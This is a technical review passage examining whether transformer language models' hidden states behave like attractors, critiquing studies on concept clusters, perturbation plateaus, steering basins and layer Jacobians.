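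Even so, the theory does not yield one attractor per concept. If the maps contract on average, in a strong sense that Vacher defines, the random process approaches the same probability distribution from every starting point, so in the long run it would not matter which prompt the model had read. For the real block, which averages instead of picking at random, the same condition implies a single fixed point for all inputs. Vacher considers such conditions too strong for ordinary networks without random picks, because their states would collapse. In a small experiment with a mixture-of-experts network, which combines several subnetworks, the version without random picks did collapse to zero. The analysis also assumes for simplicity that every layer has the same weights.

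### What happens after the chosen layer

Chytas and Singh's maps end at the chosen layer, but the model has about 5 to 14 more layers after it. A repeated contraction would keep pulling the prompts closer to its fixed point, so under the attractor account a group should be at least as tight at the last layer as at layer 19 or 24. The chosen layer is where the separation score is highest, so the score cannot exceed that value in later layers. If it falls, the prompts may be spreading out again or the means of different concepts may be moving closer together. A plot of the intra term up to the last layer would distinguish these possibilities.

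If the prompts spread apart, that would fit the late divergence that Shao and colleagues found for translations, and it would mean that prompts pass through the concept's region.

Chytas and Singh's wording also varies on how gradual the process is. In their conclusion, they write that layers "progressively" map inputs toward attractors. In an appendix, they find that three sets of fictional authors have the same best layer, and they take this to support the idea that one layer is "responsible" for all of those authors' attractors. A single decisive layer would be hard to reconcile with a map that reaches an attractor by being applied many times.

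They are more cautious elsewhere, calling the whole account a hypothesis and writing that convergence "can be understood" through iterated function systems, which is a much weaker claim than saying the layers are such a system. They add that no theory guarantees that different authors will have different regions. Their main experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, and an appendix shows similar clusters in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at different layers for each size. The appendix clusters appear in two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which mostly preserve which points are neighbours but can distort the distances between clusters.

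### Blocking questions about chosen authors

Much of the paper is about applications, which use only the concept means, not the fitted maps. The clearest test uses TOFU, a set of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because GPT-4 invented the authors, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on this set. The task is to stop a fine-tuned model from answering questions about some of the authors without damaging its other answers.

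Chytas and Singh store the mean hidden state for each blocked author at layer 24. For each new question, they compute the cosine between its hidden state and the stored mean. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the model returns a fixed refusal. The method needs no training and no data about the authors who stay available.

The table gives two scores for each case. Utility combines nine measures of how well the model answers other questions, and higher is better. ROUGE measures how much of the true answer appears in the model's answers about the blocked authors, and lower is better. ECO, the strongest competitor on most of these scores, trains a classifier to detect forbidden subjects and adds noise to the prompt.

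| Authors blocked | No blocking: utility / ROUGE | Concept means: utility / ROUGE | ECO: utility / ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 0.48 | 62.57 / 3.32 |
| 10 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 61.20 / 10.33 | 62.57 / 7.62 |
| 20 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 61.34 / 19.54 | 62.35 / 6.94 |

With two authors, the simple method blocks nearly everything without reducing utility. With 10 or 20, ECO does better on both scores. If a refusal scores about 0 and an unblocked answer keeps its original score of 97.67, a ROUGE of 19.54 means that about a fifth of the questions were not blocked. Chytas and Singh also report detecting more than 90 percent of the questions about 20 authors while utility stays high, presumably at another threshold. They chose particular thresholds for the comparison, so the results might be somewhat worse with thresholds fixed in advance.

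The test is good evidence that questions about one author have similar hidden states at layer 24, and that few other questions come as close to that author's mean. This is a practically useful form of the separation claim. But comparing a state with a stored mean works for any compact and distinct cluster, and uses no information about earlier or later layers. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* relates the classification of concepts from a few examples in LLaMa-3-8B to the geometry of the vectors at each layer. A similar geometric explanation would be enough to account for the test result, and it would not predict whether a displaced state returns.

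The similarity might come largely from the author's name, if most questions about an author contain it. A comparison with a filter that searches for the blocked names would show how much the hidden states add.

### Steering and the problem with averages

Other applications change the hidden states instead of only reading them. Chytas and Singh motivate this with the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x),

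where f is the model's own motion, y is the target mean and λ sets the strength of the intervention. The added term is itself a pull toward y. If f were zero, so that the model did nothing, every state would still move to y. Successful steering therefore can't show that f has an attractor there. In practice, they add the mean to the hidden state at one layer, which shifts all states by the same amount and does not bring any two of them closer together at that layer.

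One of these experiments is informative about the clusters, though. The researchers give the model a number and an arrow, such as "345->", without any instruction. They add a mean vector for an operation, such as subtracting 2, and check how often the model gives the right result. They compute one mean from demonstrations with two-digit numbers, one from demonstrations with three-digit numbers, and a general mean from all demonstrations.

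For subtracting 2 from three-digit numbers, the three-digit mean gave the right result in 43 percent of cases, the two-digit mean in 27 percent and the general mean in 19 percent. Across the six combinations of three operations and two number lengths, even the mean for the wrong length beat the general mean in five and tied with it in the sixth.

Chytas and Singh conclude that one concept can have several attractors and that averaging over them can give a point that belongs to none of them. This is plausible, but it weakens the idea of one stable region per meaning. "Subtract 2" means the same for 45 and 345, yet the model represents the demonstrations differently depending on the number of digits. The conclusion also shows that treating a mean as an attractor can be a mistake. Two tight clusters at −1 and 1 have a mean of 0, and in the cubic example from the first section, 0 is the unstable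 point between the basins.

### Clusters along generated text

Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, propose a similar picture, which they call Dynamical Manifold Evolution Theory, but are more explicit about how to interpret it. Hidden states move downhill on a "semantic potential", a landscape whose valleys are attractor basins, while the context also influences their movement. They call the landscape and the attractors phenomenological constructs, meaning that they are inferred from how the states behave rather than derived from the model's weights. They describe the match between terms in their equation and parts of a transformer as functional analogies.

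They also record the final layer's hidden state for each generated token, which traces the horizontal trajectory through the text, and they list analysis across layers as an open problem. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on whether related prompts converge with depth.

To test for attractors, they group the hidden states of a generated text into clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means, and compute a silhouette score. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

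(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all states. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when they blend into each other. Over 1,080 runs, the average was 0.517.

The reported average silhouette score can occur without basins. The algorithm always returns clusters, even for states that follow a smooth path with no stopping points. For example, 100 states evenly spaced along a straight line could represent text drifting steadily from one topic to another. Splitting that line in the middle gives two clusters with a silhouette score of about 0.62, higher than the reported average.

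Zhang and colleagues report that the score is significantly higher for the states in their original order than after shuffling. This is puzzling because neither k-means nor the silhouette score uses the order, so shuffling should not change the score except through random variation in the algorithm. A better baseline would be artificial paths that are as smooth as the real ones but have no preferred regions.

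They also use the silhouette score to predict text quality, but the published numbers conflict. In the main analysis, better-separated clusters go with more coherent text (coefficient 0.092), as the theory predicts. In the table of control experiments, the coefficient for the original, unshuffled data is −0.080. Both values are statistically significant, so it is unclear whether better-separated clusters go with more or less coherent text.

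## Whether displaced hidden states return to their path

A map fitted to undisturbed prompts can't show what happens to a hidden state pushed off its path. Since 2024, several groups have displaced hidden states partway through the forward pass and compared the result with an undisturbed run. They agree that trained language models tolerate surprisingly large changes. But most measured how much the output or a late layer changed, which doesn't show whether the state returned to its path.

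### Tolerating a displacement and undoing it

As the first section showed, the difference between two hidden states stays the same if a layer adds the same update to both. A layer that is completely insensitive to a displacement adds the same update to the disturbed and undisturbed runs, so the displacement passes through unchanged. The disturbed state can return to its path only if the displacement changes the layer's update in a way that opposes the displacement.

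The output can stay the same even if the displacement never shrinks. The later layers and the unembedding may make no use of the directions in which the displacement lies. It can also become relatively small as the vector grows. Suppose experimenters move the state (10, 0) to (10, 3), and the later layers add (90, 0) to the undisturbed state. What happens to the gap depends on what they add to the displaced one:

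| Update to the displaced state | Distance between the runs | Angle between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 16.7° |
| (90, 0), the same as the undisturbed state | 3 | 1.7° |
| (90, 6), further away | 9 | 5.1° |
| (90, −2), partly back | 1 | 0.6° |

All three updates reduce the angle by more than two thirds, but only the last one moves the state back. The output might barely change in all three cases, because the model normalizes the vector before computing scores for the next token. Each block also reads a normalized copy of the state, so a smaller angle makes the displacement less harmful, but the angle can shrink without any pull toward the original path. To show that the state returns, researchers have to report the raw distance as well as the angle, or correct for the growth of the vector.

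### Moving a state to points on a grid

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether displaced states in Llama 3.1 8B return to their average path. They recorded the last token's state at 64 points, one before each of the 32 attention blocks and 32 feed-forward blocks, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the recorded states vary most. They laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane defined by these directions. They then "teleported" the state to each grid point by converting the point back into a vector of 4,096 coordinates and substituting it for the model's own state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31. All runs used one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The published plots show each displaced state's path over the next 12 recording points, or six layers.

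States displaced at layer 7, 15 or 23 came closer to the undisturbed run and varied less among themselves than states displaced at layer 0, which often ended far from the average path. Displacement at layer 31 had the largest effect, but this is weak evidence about attraction because layer 31 is the final layer and only one recording point remains after the state enters it.

Fernando and Guitchounts are inconsistent about where the effect occurs. Their abstract places the attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers, and their discussion calls self-correction most robust there, although layer 0 recovered poorly and layer 23 is more than two thirds of the way through the model. The conference version of *Transformer Dynamics* reports a preliminary finding that layers 0 and 7 pull states back toward their initial positions, while later layers move them systematically to other places. Layer 7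 is the only one for which both versions report recovery.

The procedure also makes the recovery hard to interpret. A grid point fixes only two coordinates, and converting it to a full hidden state sets the other 4,094 to their average over all prompts and layers. Teleporting therefore erases nearly everything the state contained about the prompt, and the plots show a return in only two directions. If the researchers replaced only the last token's state, the one they analysed, attention could have restored the missing information from the earlier tokens. The state would then recover because the prompt was still available, whether or not a basin surrounded its path. Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that teleporting is a realistic disturbance, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other inputs.

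### Plateaus and stable regions

Other perturbation experiments began with a theoretical prediction. Many researchers believe that models represent more features, such as "French" or "past tense", than a hidden state has coordinates. They think models do this by letting the directions for different features overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then adds a little noise to the others, so the layers should need some way to suppress that noise.

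In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for such noise suppression in GPT-2 Small. They rotated the last token's state in random directions just after the first layer and measured the change in next-token probabilities. The probabilities hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves a state by 68 percent of its length. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states, the probabilities changed almost immediately. They called the region around a real state where the probabilities hardly change an activation plateau.

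Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the explanation might be trivial, for example that GPT-2 simply behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) made a stricter comparison in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They built synthetic states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active directions out of a large set. The plateaus around these states were less pronounced than those around real ones, even when their directions matched those of real states in rarity and in the angles between them. Real states evidently have some further structure that the model depends on.

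The same study describes the plateau as the "linear part" at the start of the curve, where the distance at the last layer grows in proportion to the displacement after the first layer, so the plateau is a gentle slope. A slope below 1 means the layers have shrunk the displacement, and a slope above 1 means they have enlarged it. Giglemiani and colleagues used the curves only to compare kinds of states, so they didn't conclude whether displaced states return to their path.

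Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between two real hidden states, A and B, taken from different prompts at the last token after the first layer. They ran the prompt that produced A, replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the state after the last layer moved from its original value. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, in models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with up to 7 billion parameters. Plotted against α, the distance is typically flat near both ends and jumps in between, and they call the flat parts stable regions.

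In untrained models the curves are close to straight lines. The jump gets sharper during training and is sharper in larger models. Stable regions therefore come from training, not from the architecture alone. The regions are also large. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path between two prompts typically crosses one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates change sign along the way.

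### How the plateaus form

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, tracked the same kind of interpolation through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. For the state x at a given layer, they computed its relative distance from the two undisturbed runs A and B,

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

which is 0 at A and 1 at B. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer flattening them a little more and sharpening the boundary. A state that started a fifth of the way from A to B thus became relatively closer to A.

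A fall in d rules out some trivial explanations, since d would stay the same if all three states received the same update or if all distances grew by the same factor. But d can fall without the displaced state getting any closer to A. Suppose A is at 0, the displaced state at 2 and B at 10 on a line, so that d is 2/10, or 0.2. The next layers move A and the displaced state 20 to the left and B 20 to the right. The positions are now −20, −18 and 30, and d has fallen to 2/50, or 0.04. The displaced state is still 2 away from A, and d fell only because B moved farther away.

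Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the plateaus to the feed-forward blocks. When they fixed the output of every feed-forward block at its average over the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, but fixing the attention outputs had only a small effect. This suggests that GPT-2 Large doesn't need to attend to the earlier tokens again to produce a plateau, though doing so was a possible explanation for the recovery in the grid experiment. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, so normalization doesn't explain the plateaus either, at least in a model trained to work without it.

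### Which displacements have the most effect

If layers suppress noise and preserve features, a displacement along a feature should have more effect than an equally large one that mixes several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings on stable regions, so the result may depend on the version of the model or the method.)

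They displaced each state by rotating it. For a state a and a unit vector d at right angles to it, the rotated state is

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d.

The rotated vector a(α) has the same length as a at every angle α, so changes in length cannot cause any effect. The researchers rotated the vector after layer 2 and measured the distance from the undisturbed run at the second-to-last layer. They repeated this for 30 anchor inputs, each the final token of a five-token web text, and took the median distance. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median crosses a threshold.

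Their best candidates for features were contrastive directions. To get one for gender, for example, they averaged the differences in hidden states across at least 30 matched pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also used directions from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. For comparison, they used random directions, the main directions of variation in ordinary text, and differences between randomly paired texts.

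Suppose two directions at right angles to each other break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture that lies at an angle φ between them breaks it at some α that satisfies, for a suitable exponent p,

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the displacement matters, once each direction has been scaled by its sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, a mixed displacement has to be larger than one along either direction alone to break the plateau. For instance, if each direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an equal mixture breaks it at 30 degrees when p is 2, at 32 degrees when p is 2.4, and at close to 45 degrees when p is very large.

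| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The candidate features stand out from all three comparison groups, and the contrastive result held across five other models, different layers and different measures of the response. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell to about 2. As the 32-degree example shows, the preference for pure directions is modest. It may be stronger for the model's actual features, because the candidates only approximate them. In a small network with known features, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the directions were somewhat misaligned.

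This is good evidence that the layers respond selectively, but it doesn't measure whether displaced states return to their path. The threshold was half the largest response to the less responsive of the two directions, so a state can be on the plateau and still end up further from the undisturbed run than it was after layer 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that plateaus might not be signs of error correction. The alternatives they mention are a learned robustness related to broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that maps states back to the lower-dimensional set on which real states lie.

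### Real and synthetic states on a circle

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, make the strongest case so far for basins across layers. They too keep the length of the state fixed, but they follow it all the way around a circle. For a state x of length ‖x‖, with x̂ the unit vector in its direction and u a unit vector at right angles to it, the circle is

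γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

At θ = 0, γ(θ) is the original state, and at 180 degrees it is the opposite vector. Passing every point of the circle through one or more layers gives another closed curve, η(θ). The researchers measure norm growth, which is the length of each output vector divided by the length of its input, ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖. They also measure the speed of the output curve, ‖dη/dθ‖. The layers spread neighbouring points apart where the speed is high and pack them more densely where it is low.

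They chose circles after having trouble with straight lines. The layers added an almost constant update to the very long vectors at the ends of a line, and a constant update leaves a displacement unchanged. In many of the experiments they also removed the prompt, leaving only the special token that starts each text. Attention then has no earlier words from which to restore a disturbed state, so the objection to the grid experiment doesn't apply to these experiments.

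In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, norm growth is moderate around natural states (those from real text) and much higher further around the circle. Within this region of lower growth, there is often a slight peak at the natural state itself. Synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as natural ones also fall in this region, but usually not at a peak, and at many layers their norm shrinks. Shrinking requires an update that points partly against the state, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions.

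A simple threshold on norm growth can distinguish natural states from synthetic ones. Finlayson and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural state scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, where 0.5 is chance. At the best layer, it was 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. It was much lower at some other layers, including 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama, but the difference was large over most of the network, so it does not result from choosing the best layer afterwards.

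As synthetic states pass through more layers, their norm growth approaches that of natural states. The researchers interpret this as the layers routing them toward more natural regions, and it is their most direct evidence of error correction across depth. However, a synthetic state has no undisturbed path of its own to return to, so the experiment only tests whether unusual states come to behave like normal ones in general. Dilution could also explain the change. If a synthetic vector has length 10 and the layers add updates with a combined length of 40, most of the sum is the layers' own output, and it may resemble a natural state for that reason even if the original error remains. The shrinking at many layers is evidence against dilution as the whole explanation, because the updates at those layers remove part of the state.

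### Barriers between states

The word "basin" in the paper refers mainly to the speed of the curve, which dips at natural states and peaks about 90 degrees away on either side. For a single layer, synthetic states have much the same profile. When Finlayson and colleagues run a circle containing two natural states through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama, the speed is low near each state and high between them. They call the high part a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic states usually share one dip with no barrier. Barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, using 128 new pairs of natural states.

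One would expect a barrier at the border between two attractors, where small differences grow. In the cubic example from the first section, the border was the unstable point at 0. But the dips are low only relative to the peaks around them. If the layers passed every state on unchanged, the speed on a circle of radius 10 would be 10 per radian everywhere. A dip to 15 between peaks of 40 would count as a basin in these plots, although even there the layers would be enlarging small displacements by half. Finlayson and colleagues say that they are mainly interested in relative expansion, so their plots show where displacements grow least. To determine whether displacements there shrink in absolute terms, one would need the size of the derivatives.

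### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering, which adds a vector to hidden states, works by carrying a state over a barrier into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they looked along the direction from average states for harmless requests to average states for harmful ones. States from a helpful answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one dip, and states from a refusal to help with poisoning someone lay in another. When they moved only the state of the sky answer's first token into the refusal dip, the model refused to answer, and the states of later tokens also fell into that dip.

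This shows that crossing the barrier has a lasting effect on the text, but part of that persistence comes from generation. Once the model produces the first word of a refusal, that word becomes context for later tokens, so their states belong to a different prompt. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from any tendency of the layers to keep a single token's state in its new basin.

In the language experiment, the researchers averaged the layer-16 states of Wikipedia texts in English, Chinese and Greek, and subtracted one average from another to get steering vectors. Maps of the plane spanned by the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions show three basins, one per language, and the English basin is the largest. Adding the English-to-Chinese vector to a state from an English text often makes the next token Chinese.

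If steering fails because the vector stops short of the Chinese basin or overshoots it, choosing the strength separately for each state should help. The adaptive method probes the circle along the steering direction, finds the dip that contains the current state, and moves the state to the bottom of the deepest dip beyond it, up to a maximum strength. If the only other dip lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method leaves the state unchanged. If there is no second dip, which happened in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, it uses a fixed strength.

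The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese and how often it clearly belonged to another language. Each test set has 10,000 tokens. The tuned method uses the single strength that worked best on 1,000 other Wikipedia states, and the oracle uses whichever strength gave the best result for each state.

| Method | Wikipedia: Chinese / other (%) | Other web text: Chinese / other (%) |
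|---|---|---|
| Untuned vector | 59.23 / 17.16 | 58.61 / 18.74 |
| Tuned strength | 68.07 / 11.18 | 74.81 / 8.18 |
| Adaptive strength | 69.10 / 10.55 | 77.94 / 6.61 |
| Oracle | 79.13 / 4.43 | 82.36 / 3.92 |

The adaptive method beats the tuned one everywhere, and the researchers report that all the differences are statistically significant. Their introduction gives the gain as 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 percent more Chinese ones, which are relative changes on the general web text. On Wikipedia, non-Chinese tokens fall by about 6 percent, and the share of Chinese tokens is still ten percentage points below the oracle's.

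The location of the dips is evidently useful for deciding how far to move each state, which supports the idea that the basins matter for the output. But the comparison leaves out a simpler rule, which is to move each state until its component along the steering direction equals the average for Chinese text. That rule would also adapt the strength to each state, without using speeds or basins. If it did equally well, the improvement would come from adapting the strength, and the basins would be one of several ways to do so.

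### Opposing updates and surviving traces

A displaced hidden state can return to its path only if later updates oppose the displacement, and there is some evidence that layers produce such updates. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity between a layer's update and the next layer's was about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern is absent from untrained models and emerges during pretraining.

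The researchers also varied the strength of one layer's update and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer therefore opposes at least this kind of displacement, removing part of the excess when the update is stronger. However, Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as layers adding candidate features and the following layers removing unsuitable ones, which doesn't involve a stable region for each meaning. Their Jacobian measurements also show that the layers reinforce displacements in some directions. GPT-2, where researchers first found plateaus, is one of the two model families without the pattern, so plateaus can't depend on it.

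Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Detecting the Disturbance*, although they were studying whether the model can report changes to its own states. They added a vector for a concept such as "trumpets" to the hidden states of one sentence's tokens. They report that in the following layers, the disturbed states turned back toward the undisturbed ones and the component along the injected direction decayed. The decay is important because growth of the hidden state alone would reduce the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states, but would not shrink that component.

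The two findings together don't prove that the whole displacement shrank. The layers could convert a displacement along the injected direction into an equally large one along another direction. The original component would then disappear, and if the hidden state also grew, the angle would shrink too. Measuring the length of the full difference between the runs at each layer would show whether the whole displacement shrank.

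The main experiments in the same study show that some trace of an early displacement survives. The researchers presented ten sentences, disturbed one of them, and asked the model which one it was. With an injection of strength 5 at layer 2, the model's highest-scoring answer was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the injection came at about layer 8 or later, accuracy fell to chance. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to competition between attention, which carries the signal to the final token, and recovery, which weakens it. But a late injection also leaves fewer layers to use the signal, so the drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence for recovery.

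The successful early detections matter more for the attractor claim. The disturbed tokens belong to the sentence, but the answer comes from the final token, so attention must have copied information about the disturbance to other tokens before the disturbance faded. Even if every disturbed token's state returned exactly to its path, the full array of hidden states, which determines what the model does next, would not have returned.

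*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) measures the cosine between hidden states in runs on damaged and clean text, at the position where the model makes its prediction. It also trains a classifier to tell from the hidden states whether the input was damaged. A rising cosine would show that the damaged run is aligning with the clean one, and the classifier can detect remaining differences too small to affect the cosine.

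### Whether related prompts share a basin

The attractor claim is about groups of related inputs, which most of these experiments don't test. Finlayson and colleagues paired natural states from random positions in random documents. The barriers between these states show that unrelated tokens occupy different basins, but not that two sentences about the same thing share one. The researchers expect a more complicated picture for very similar states, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, and suggest that these may lie along a continuous low-dimensional surface.

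Janiak and colleagues interpolated between two similar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". The curve was almost straight, without the jump they saw for dissimilar endings, and they concluded that similar prompts probably belong to the same stable region. But they also found nearly straight curves in untrained models, which they concluded had no stable regions. The curve shows the change in output as a share of its final value, so its shape can't distinguish a shared region from the absence of regions. The total change should also be small inside a shared region, so the absolute distance between the two outputs would help to distinguish them.

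In their larger analysis, the pairs of random text fragments with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, while those with the steepest curves ended in different ones. In one gentle pair, a fragment about someone striking up a tune and another about selling furniture both end in "the". This is unsurprising because the last token's state still depends heavily on the token itself after a single layer. However, the stable regions found there could correspond to the final word more than to the meaning of the prompt. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

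An English sentence and its Chinese translation are closely related inputs, but their states would fall in different language basins, with a barrier between them along the steering direction. The refusal basin is closer to what the attractor claim requires, because it contains the states of many different tokens that belong to the same kind of answer. But it is a basin along only one chosen direction, and two refusals that share it may still have a barrier between them in another direction.

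There is also reason to doubt that error correction would merge related prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that displacements along meaningful directions break the plateau sooner than displacements along mixtures of those directions. The difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home" lies along a meaningful direction, so a mechanism that preserves features should keep it. Paraphrases differ less in meaning, so the layers might remove more of the difference between them, but these experiments didn't use paraphrases.

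A suitable test could start with pairs of paraphrases and pairs of unrelated inputs, all ending in the same token. If paraphrases share a basin, the path between their states at a middle layer should have no barrier, while the path between unrelated states usually should. Experimenters would then displace the hidden state of one paraphrase in several directions, including some that change its meaning, and record its raw distance from the undisturbed run and from the other paraphrases after every layer.

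## Whether layers contract or expand distances between states

Displacement experiments test only the displacements that researchers choose, but a layer's Jacobian describes how the layer changes any small displacement. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. If J is the Jacobian at a state x, and another state differs from x by a small gap δ, the gap after the layer is approximately Jδ. The layer contracts the gap if Jδ is shorter than δ. Near a point attractor, gaps in every direction would have to shrink over the remaining layers. Near a larger attractor, such as a ring, gaps along the ring could persist, but gaps leading off it would have to shrink.

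### Why contraction needs a direction

A layer can contract distances between states in some directions and expand them in others. Suppose a layer halves the first coordinate of the gap between any two states and doubles the second. The gap (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0), and (0, 1) becomes (0, 2). The factors 0.5 and 2 are the singular values of the layer's Jacobian. In general, a Jacobian turns a small sphere of displacements into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes relative to the sphere's radius.

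The distance between two states can shrink over some layers and grow over later ones. Suppose each layer halves the first coordinate of the gap between the states and doubles the second. If the gap starts at (1, 0.01), its length falls to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15 over the first three layers, so an experimenter who stopped there would report contraction. The length then rises to 0.17 and 0.32 over the next two layers and reaches 1.28 by the seventh.

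For a stretch of T layers, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define the finite-time Lyapunov exponents as

χᵢ = (1/T) log sᵢ,

where the sᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian for the whole stretch. Three of the example layers together have singular values 0.125 and 8, so the exponents are −0.69 and 0.69.

The Jacobian for several consecutive layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, but its singular values are generally not the products of the layers' singular values. If one layer halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave the gap between any two states unchanged, even though each layer has a largest singular value of 2. Stretching accumulates only if the gap leaves one layer in a direction that the next layer also stretches.

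This literature also uses eigenvalues, which determine whether gaps eventually shrink to zero when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, so repeated application shrinks every gap to zero, but the first application turns the gap (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. When all eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, only non-normal matrices, which lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, can lengthen a gap. A standard transformer applies each layer once, so the layer's singular values determine whether a gap shrinks at that layer.

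### When a residual layer contracts

A layer adds its update to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is I + U, where I leaves a gap unchanged and U is the Jacobian of the update. Jaca and colleagues write out the squared length of the gap after the layer:

‖δ + Uδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Uδ‖² + 2 δ·(Uδ).

The gap δ between two states shrinks only if the change in the update, Uδ, opposes it strongly enough for the negative term 2δ·Uδ to outweigh ‖Uδ‖². If the gap has length 1 and the update changes by 0.5 at right angles to it, the gap grows to 1.12. A change of this size shrinks the gap only if the cosine between the two is below −0.25. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a layer slightly enlarges the gap when its update changes in a direction unrelated to it.

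By the same formula, the Jacobian of the update alone can be misleading about whether a layer contracts or expands a gap. If U multiplies a gap by −1.5, the update's outputs are farther apart than its inputs, but the layer as a whole halves the gap's length. If U multiplies the gap by 0.5, the update's outputs are closer together than its inputs, but the layer lengthens the gap by half.

An earlier study of measured Jacobians, *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), uses the Jacobian of the update without the skip connection, which carries the old state forward. It measures how closely the singular vectors of different blocks align, both across depth and across tokens. This alignment is relevant to whether stretching accumulates across layers, but it doesn't establish whether a layer contracts distances.

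More recent measurements suggest that expansion accumulates less across layers than per-layer figures imply. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared the main output directions of one layer's Jacobian with the main input directions of the next layer's. The overlap was at or near the level expected for random directions. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch displacements more, while the stretched directions of consecutive layers become less aligned. In two small models, the exponent for the whole stack settled within the first 3 percent of training, although the per-layer exponents kept growing.

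### Tiny displacements in a reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues measured the effects of the separate parts of a layer and the combined effect of whole layers. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason in text before answering. They got qualitatively identical results when they repeated this part of their work on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct.

In the feed-forward blocks, the largest singular value is above 1 in every layer, and the average squared stretch over random directions is above 1 in all but the first few layers. The attention measurements cover the whole prompt, because a change to one token can alter the updates to all later tokens. For attention, the largest singular value is also above 1 in every layer, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. These figures describe the updates without the skip connection,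 so they show that the blocks are sensitive but not that the layers expand distances.

Normalization is described as the main limit on growth in the distance between states. RMSNorm removes the part of a displacement (the difference between two states) that lies along the state itself and divides the rest by the state's root mean square. This weakens only the displacement that the next block reads, so normalization can limit growth but cannot move a state back by itself.

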